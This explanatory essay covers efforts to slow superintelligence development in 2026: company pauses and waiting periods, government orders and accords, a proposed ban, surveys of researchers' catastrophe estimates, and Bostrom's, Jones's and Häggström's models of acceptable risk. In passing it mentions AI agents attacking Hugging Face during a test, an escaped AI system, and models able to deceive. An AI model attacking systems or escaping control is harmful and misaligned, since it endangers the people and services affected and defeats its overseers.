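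Critics doubted that Anthropic gave up much by delaying. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or could check the new one. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying a model for more than a month, and it released two other models in November. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, though index funds also had to buy them that day. Tech Trenches still believes there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic had also held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei said this probably used up a significant part of a several-month lead.

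Anthropic also introduced a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Such a rule would limit how fast an intelligence explosion could proceed. Even if research and training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations of models a year, each helping to build the next, and a 90-day wait would allow four. The wait would not guarantee that people used the time well, and a fault that took four months to find could still reach the next generation. Anthropic's rule exempts safety research, and the company decides which research counts.

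In its statement the same day, OpenAI proposed limits, which would change over time, on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Developers would also have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold of capability. OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options. OpenAI did not give a number for any limit or say who would enforce the limits.

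OpenAI also decided to publish its own progress on this measure. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, telling rivals how capable a team is can increase the danger when enmity is high. But companies cannot agree on a threshold without a shared measure, and the model does not account for such agreements.

### Promises and legal duties

These pauses show that AI companies can slow down, at least briefly. But the developers chose when to stop and when to start again, so the pauses are not evidence that anyone could force a company to slow down.

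The US government came closest to using such a power. According to ARY News, it cited national security earlier in the year to block the release of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies complied voluntarily until it reversed the orders. In June, President Trump signed an executive order that gives the government 30 days for a preliminary review of the most powerful American models before their release. Both measures concern release, but a model can do damage before it is released, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. California law requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not limit how fast they may work.

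Agreements reached in September rely on goodwill. Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* reports that the accord is voluntary. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* reports that the United States also announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a continuing dialogue on superintelligence. The channel could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI system for a deliberate attack by the other, but neither government agreed to slow AI development.

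Both governments had rejected Amodei's September proposal. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump replied "whoever wins AI wins" and China called the plan a "Cold War playbook". In the race model, these responses are signs of high enmity.

Proposals to ban superintelligence have attracted unusually broad support. In October 2025, more than 850 people called for a halt to developing it until there was scientific consensus that it could be safe and significant public support for building it. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, according to the Romanian report *Peste 850 de oameni de știință cer interzicerea dezvoltării superinteligenţei artificiale*.

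The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would turn a similar demand into law. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again. Common Dreams reports that Senator Sanders wants the incoming Democratic majority to act. Hinton has warned that Congress has "maybe a year" left. A president who opposes any slowdown could veto the bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses.

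Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) sets out a less drastic law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement and limits on the pace of frontier development. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), companies would have to assess risks before each training run and before release, and a regulator could block a model that was too dangerous. If Congress passed such a law, a company could no longer end its own pause simply because a rival was catching up.

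### The case against pausing

If a superintelligence would save lives, more people could die if it is delayed. Bostrom and colleagues note that people who care greatly about their own survival, or their family's, have reason to want it soon enough to benefit. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, though even the best superintelligence could not save them all. Amodei feels the harm of delay personally, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still favours slowing down because he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. People could also keep using existing models for medical research while developers stopped training more powerful ones, which would reduce the harm from the delay.

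The extra time is valuable only if researchers have something useful to study. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He considers current models a "gold mine" of information about how to build AI well.

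A pause could also end in a sudden jump. Suppose a law stops large training runs for two years, but companies keep buying chips and improving their methods. If their computing power and the efficiency of their methods both double each year, the first run after the pause could be 16 times as powerful as the last run before it. Without a pause, developers might have reached the same level in several steps and studied the models in between. Anthropic's delay has a mild version of this problem. Its smaller research projects are continuing, and Amodei expects them to recover part of the lost time, UA.News reports. Governments could prevent a jump by also limiting the stock of chips, or by gradually raising the permitted size of training runs when the pause ends.

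Regulators might misuse the power to stop AI development. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complains that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but doesn't address how to align the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the largest companies to write the rules and keep others out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Fewer competitors would usually lower the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but would also concentrate power. Shared control of the regulator and a right of appeal to the courts would make abuse harder, but would also slow efforts to stop a dangerous system.

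Many American politicians and executives argue that any slowdown would let China take the lead. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, but he estimates that the American lead is rarely more than a year. He wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to protect models from theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. These measures might lengthen the lead, but they could also increase hostility and make an agreement harder to reach.

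Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than any plausible American lead (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

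China would have a reason to prolong such talks while its companies caught up, and the United States would have to decide when to abandon the talks. The United States would also need a way to check what Chinese developers were doing. Anthropic says that AI training is far easier to hide than a missile silo. The largest data centres are an exception, because they use as much electricity as a city and are visible to satellites. A limit on them would be easier to check than a limit on research into better methods, which a small team could continue in an ordinary office.

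## How likely a good outcome is, and how much risk it would justify

Whether years of slowdown are worth the lives lost in the meantime depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much risk people should accept for the chance of a very good outcome. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the likelihood of a catastrophe can't be estimated from past cases. The usual substitute is to ask people who work on AI, and their estimates vary widely.

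### What AI researchers expect

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an early survey of four groups of experts, conducted in 2012 and 2013. About 170 people replied. They expected machines to go from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence in less than 30 years, and put the chance of a bad or extremely bad result for humanity at about one in three. Some had attended conferences on human-level AI, so they probably took the idea more seriously than most of their colleagues did.

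Later surveys were much larger. In October 2023 AI Impacts questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that about 68 per cent thought superhuman AI was more likely to turn out well than badly. But nearly half of these optimists saw at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, and 59 per cent of the pessimists saw at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely good one.

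AI Impacts also asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

The next survey, which AI Impacts presents in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, took place in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. According to the Hungarian report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), the median answer to the same question had doubled to 10 per cent, while the mean had risen only to 18.3 per cent. The mean suggests a smaller change in opinion than the median does. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one popular answer to the next.

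The estimates behind these averages varied widely. A quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1 per cent or less and a quarter put it at 25 per cent or more, including some who put it at 100 per cent. Hanania concludes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the field cannot agree on anything. The researchers agreed more about whether the risk was worth studying, and Portfolio reports that 72 per cent wanted more research on AI safety. But 34 per cent wanted AI to develop faster over the next five years, 34 per cent wanted it to develop more slowly, and 29 per cent preferred the current pace. A researcher who thinks the risk is 10 per cent might still oppose a slowdown because she thinks it would not help or that the benefits are worth the risk.

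In a 2025 study of the reasons for such disagreement, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell roughly into two groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent they might not be able to control. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least worried experts tended to know the least about such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to look them up.

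### How the question and the sample change the answer

In both AI Impacts surveys, the question covered severe disempowerment as well as extinction. People often leave out disempowerment when they repeat the result. For example, in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI gives the median view as a 10 per cent chance that the technology "kills us all". But a researcher could have answered 10 per cent while thinking extinction almost impossible, if they saw a 10 per cent chance that machines would rule over comfortable but permanently powerless humans.

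Several other estimates of about 10 per cent refer to quite different events:

| Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, with no time limit | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Nearly the same, if development continues unimpeded | median 40–60%, mean 50.5% |
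| More than 270 experts, for the MIT AI Risk Initiative | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years, without more safeguards | 10% |
| 103 AI researchers, October 2026 | An AI catastrophe this century | more than four in ten said at least 10% |

The MIT figure reported in NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* provides little evidence about extinction, because a single cyberattack could cause $100 billion in losses without killing anyone. News coverage can also change a forecast's time limit. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. A summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changes "the next decade" to "this decade", which would end about six years sooner.

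Even carefully worded questions can produce inconsistent answers. In 2023, AI Impacts tried four versions of its question about very bad outcomes. The median answer was 5 per cent for three of them and 10 per cent for the fourth, according to its *FAQ*. The fourth asked only about catastrophes that happen because people cannot control AI, so it should have drawn a lower answer than a question about AI causing a catastrophe for any reason. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked about the automation of every occupation, they gave a date of 2098. People who give dates 56 years apart for such similar events probably don't have precise probabilities of extinction in mind either.

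The choice of respondents matters at least as much. The people at the Harvard event had chosen to hear about existential risk, and their mean estimate was about three times that of the researchers. The researchers had also selected themselves to some extent, since only 10 per cent of the 19,874 people AI Impacts invited in 2024 responded. Among those who responded, 51 per cent put the risk at 10 per cent or more. If none of the others would have put it that high, which is very unlikely, the share among everyone invited would be about 5 per cent.

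A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) raises the problem of non-response bias in the 2023 survey, which had a response rate of 15 per cent. AI Impacts found that most of the groups of researchers it checked had responded at similar rates, but it could not compare the opinions of people who replied with those of people who did not. The latest survey could also understate researchers' worry, because researchers at the leading AI companies, some of whom are very worried, now publish less often in the places from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

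Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a more basic objection, that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI could cause it. Portfolio also mentions another study, which put an open question to more than 4,000 AI researchers. Only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can think there is a real chance that AI will cause extinction and still worry more about something else.

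In a poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, 48.5 per cent expected AI to have a good effect on humanity in the long run and 29.1 per cent a bad one, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. But Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten of the researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century.

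Together, the surveys are good evidence that many informed people think a catastrophe is possible and that more of them expect a good outcome than a bad one, but they give little support to any particular number.

### The risk that existing people might accept

Even if the risk were exactly 10 per cent, people would still have to decide whether it was too high. Bostrom argues that someone who wants to live as long as possible might accept far more. He begins with a choice between building superintelligence immediately and never building it. Without it, he assumes, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. With it, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the machine kills everyone at once, building it raises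 life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds if x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the condition becomes (1 − x) × 60 > 40, so x must be below one third.

The general formula also allows for a change in the quality of life. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly risk of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching is better if:

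x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

If life after the launch were twice as good, the limit would rise from 97.1 to 98.6 per cent in the first case and from one third to two thirds in the second.

The arithmetic is correct, but life expectancy is an odd way to judge such a gamble. At a risk of 97 per cent, everyone would almost certainly die at once, and the small chance of enormously long lives would offset those deaths only on average. Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery also understates the stakes, because a patient who dies in surgery usually leaves a family behind. If superintelligence killed everyone, it would also kill her children and anyone who might have finished her work or remembered her.

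The surveys also don't give a value for x, because their risk estimates include disempowerment, which might leave people alive for a long time, and allow for the possibility that nobody ever builds a superintelligence. A researcher who thought there was an even chance that someone would build one, and a 20 per cent chance that it would then kill everyone, would put the overall risk at 10 per cent, but her value for x would be 20 per cent.

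### How long to wait

Few people face a choice between now and never, since safety research could lower the risk in the meantime. Waiting also means that more people die before the launch. The best moment comes when these effects balance, which in Bostrom's basic model happens when the risk has fallen to:

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Here r is the rate at which research shrinks the risk. If the risk never shrinks, r is zero and the formula gives 97 per cent again. If it falls by 10 per cent a year, r is about 0.105 and the target is 19 per cent.

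| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below | Wait if risk is now 20% | Wait if risk is now 50% | Wait if risk is now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 97% | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

When alignment research makes quick progress, a short wait is enough. When it makes hardly any, waiting achieves little, so the model recommends launching despite a very high risk, and stopping only if the risk is above 97 per cent. The model recommends the longest waits when progress is between these extremes.

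The acceptable risk falls if people care less about the distant future, because most of the benefit is years of life centuries away, while the danger is immediate. With a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the highest risk that would justify launching when research makes no progress falls from 97 to 44 per cent. If life after the launch were twice as good, that limit would rise to 72 per cent. A large enough improvement in quality reverses the effect of discounting, because impatient people then want the better life to start sooner.

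People may also value extra years less when they already expect many. Few would take a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. Bostrom models this with a modest degree of risk aversion taken from health economics. Suppose that the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth of its value each year, that people discount the future at 3 per cent a year, and that life after the launch is twice as good. Risk aversion then lengthens the best wait before launch from 6.7 years to 8.4, when the risk is still 20.6 per cent.

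His advice to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth" comes from the further assumption that safety research would go fastest just after developers had built a system capable of becoming superintelligent but before they released it. Until then, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which findings will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help make it safe. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at an annual rate of 5 per cent before the system exists, 70 per cent for the first 0.3 years afterwards, 25 per cent for the following year, and 5 per cent after that.

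Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent, and developers can either build the system at once or take five years over it. In both cases they then pause for 1.3 years before release:

| | Build at once, then pause | Take five years, then pause |
|---|---|---|
| Years until launch | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| Risk of catastrophe at launch | 26% | 20% |
| Chance that an average person survives until and through the launch | 72% | 68% |

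The fast route is more likely to kill everyone, yet it gives the average living person a better chance of survival, because about 12 per cent of people would die during the slow route's extra five years. The advice depends on a burst of safety progress once the system exists, and nobody knows how large that would be. It also requires a developer who can pause before deployment while rivals catch up, and a system that does no damage during the pause. The second condition may not hold, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in a test.

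Developers would also learn during the pause how dangerous the system was. Bostrom models a series of tests, one each time the risk has fallen by another fifth. A system with a 20 per cent chance of causing catastrophe fails a test 20 per cent of the time. If its risk stayed the same, it would pass three tests about half the time, so the tests mainly catch the most dangerous systems. Even so, in a scenario where the system is five years away and safety progress is fairly quick, testing lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent and lengthens the average wait by a year and a half. In another scenario, developers launch two years earlier because the system passes its tests, at a slightly higher risk. In either case, tests help only if the people in charge are willing to delay when a system fails.

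### Who would gain, and who has agreed

The figure of 1,400 years matters more than any other assumption in the basic model, and it depends on superintelligence stopping people from ageing. If there were only a one in ten chance of that, and people otherwise lived no longer than now, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the acceptable risk would fall from 97 to 77 per cent. With a one in a hundred chance, the acceptable risk would be 25 per cent.

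The same arithmetic applies if the treatment certainly works but only some people get it. If one person in a hundred lived 1,400 years and everyone else lived another 40, a 25 per cent risk of universal death would leave average life expectancy unchanged. But 99 per cent of people would be taking that risk without gaining any extra years. The medical promise of superintelligence therefore gives a reason to accept danger only to people who can expect to benefit from it.

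The best time to launch also depends on a person's age. If the risk stood at 50 per cent and fell by 10 per cent a year, then by the formula above an 80-year-old with eight years left should want to launch immediately, while a 20-year-old with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years. By then the older person would have about an 80 per cent chance of being dead. Bostrom adds that people who are ill, poor or miserable have less to lose, so a society that gives extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice recommend, should launch sooner. However, the poor would gain only if they received the treatment, and they are usually the last to get expensive medicine.

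Medicine could improve without superintelligence, which would strengthen the case for delaying it. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 per cent within five years. It might then make sense to delay superintelligence for 50 years, because most people now alive could still expect to live to see it. He doubts that such treatments will come quickly, because clinical trials are slow. But if narrower AI systems can speed up research on ageing, people could have some of the benefit of superintelligence without the largest risk.

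In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects mainly to what the calculations leave out. He thinks most people's preferences are nothing like a wish to maximise the length and quality of their own lives. If someone offered them a life of 1,000 years in return for even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030, he expects they would reject the question itself. He offers no survey to support this guess, though it fits the common refusal of the coin flip.

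Häggström summarises Bostrom as arguing that people's concern for one another is mostly mutual, so it roughly cancels out. If a father wants his daughter to have the treatment, she probably wants him to have it too. This argument works for people alive now, but it leaves out concern for generations not yet born.

Häggström's main demand is consent. Nobody could opt out of the launch of a superintelligence the way a heart patient can refuse surgery. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks instead for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Even then, a 60 per cent majority would decide for more than three billion people who had not agreed, as well as for children too young to be asked. A majority that refused would also impose its choice on dying people who wanted to take the risk, because they would lose their only chance.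 Still, failing to provide a cure that does not yet exist is different from doing something that might kill people who have objected.

Polls suggest that the public has not consented to this gamble, though pollsters have not asked about it directly. In a poll that Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the speed was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. But Americans do not want to stop AI development altogether, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, and they make up only about 4 per cent of humanity.

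Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on his numbers, and says that other important factors must be considered before deciding which timing is best overall. Häggström still objects that a policymaker may remember the advice about timing and forget these qualifications. That is a fair complaint about how Bostrom presents his results, but it doesn't show that the calculation is wrong given its assumptions.

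### More wealth or longer lives

The economist Charles Jones reached a more cautious result by concentrating on wealth. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), he supposes that AI makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction for each year that people use it. They can stop at any time and keep what they have gained. He takes a year of life to be worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. As people grow richer, their lives become more valuable compared with further consumption, so at some point they should stop. That point comes when:

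value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly extinction risk

With Jones's figures, the right-hand side is 10. How long it takes to get from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks, which economists measure with γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and if γ is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before.

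| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times the starting level | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2.4% |

With γ at 1, people would accept a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With γ at 2, they would stop after less than five years. On the same assumptions, even immediate, unlimited wealth would justify a one-off extinction risk of only one in seven, because people who are already comfortable gain little from buying more.

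Bostrom notes that the tolerable risk in Jones's model is much higher if AI also reduces deaths. A second car is worth less to its owner than the first, but a tenth decade of healthy life may be worth nearly as much as the ninth. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what people expect a superintelligence to provide. A 10 per cent risk would be too high for someone who expected only faster growth and whose γ was 2 or more, but acceptable to someone who expected another 20 healthy years and wanted to maximise life expectancy.

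### If future people count

Both calculations change if people who do not yet exist also matter. Bostrom made the best-known case for this in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He estimated that each second of delay in settling the group of galaxies around ours loses at least 100 trillion potential human lives. He still concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a tiny fraction of those potential lives, while extinction would lose all of them. By his estimate, lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

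In the same paper, he observed that speed matters more on a person-affecting view. His 2026 paper develops that side of the argument, so it is less of a reversal than it may appear. He leaves the impersonal side for later work, which Häggström criticises because superintelligence might arrive before that work is done.

The two views differ by a factor of roughly three million in how much a year's delay must reduce existential risk to be justified. Häggström quotes Bostrom's 2013 claim that reducing this risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. The claim assumes that at least 10 million billion people could live in the future, since a hundred-millionth of that number is 100 million. On this assumption, a year's delay in which 62 million people died would be justified if it cut the risk by about six-tenths of a millionth of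 a percentage point. In Bostrom's basic model for existing people, with the risk at 20 per cent, a year's delay has to cut it by about 1.9 percentage points.

On a person-affecting view, vast future populations give no one alive today a reason to accept an earlier death. The impersonal case also assumes the future would be good, since extra centuries of a cruel civilisation would be no benefit.

The impersonal view does not recommend waiting for millions of years in practice either, because humanity might destroy itself some other way first. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder in which the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement falls to the level of this background risk. Suppose the risk from superintelligence starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, as in the case where existing people should wait 9.4 years. If other dangers had a 0.2 per cent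 chance each year of destroying civilisation, the invented figure used earlier for war and pandemics, the best wait would be about 31 years and the risk at launch just under 2 per cent. With a background risk of 1 per cent a year, the best wait would be about 17 years.
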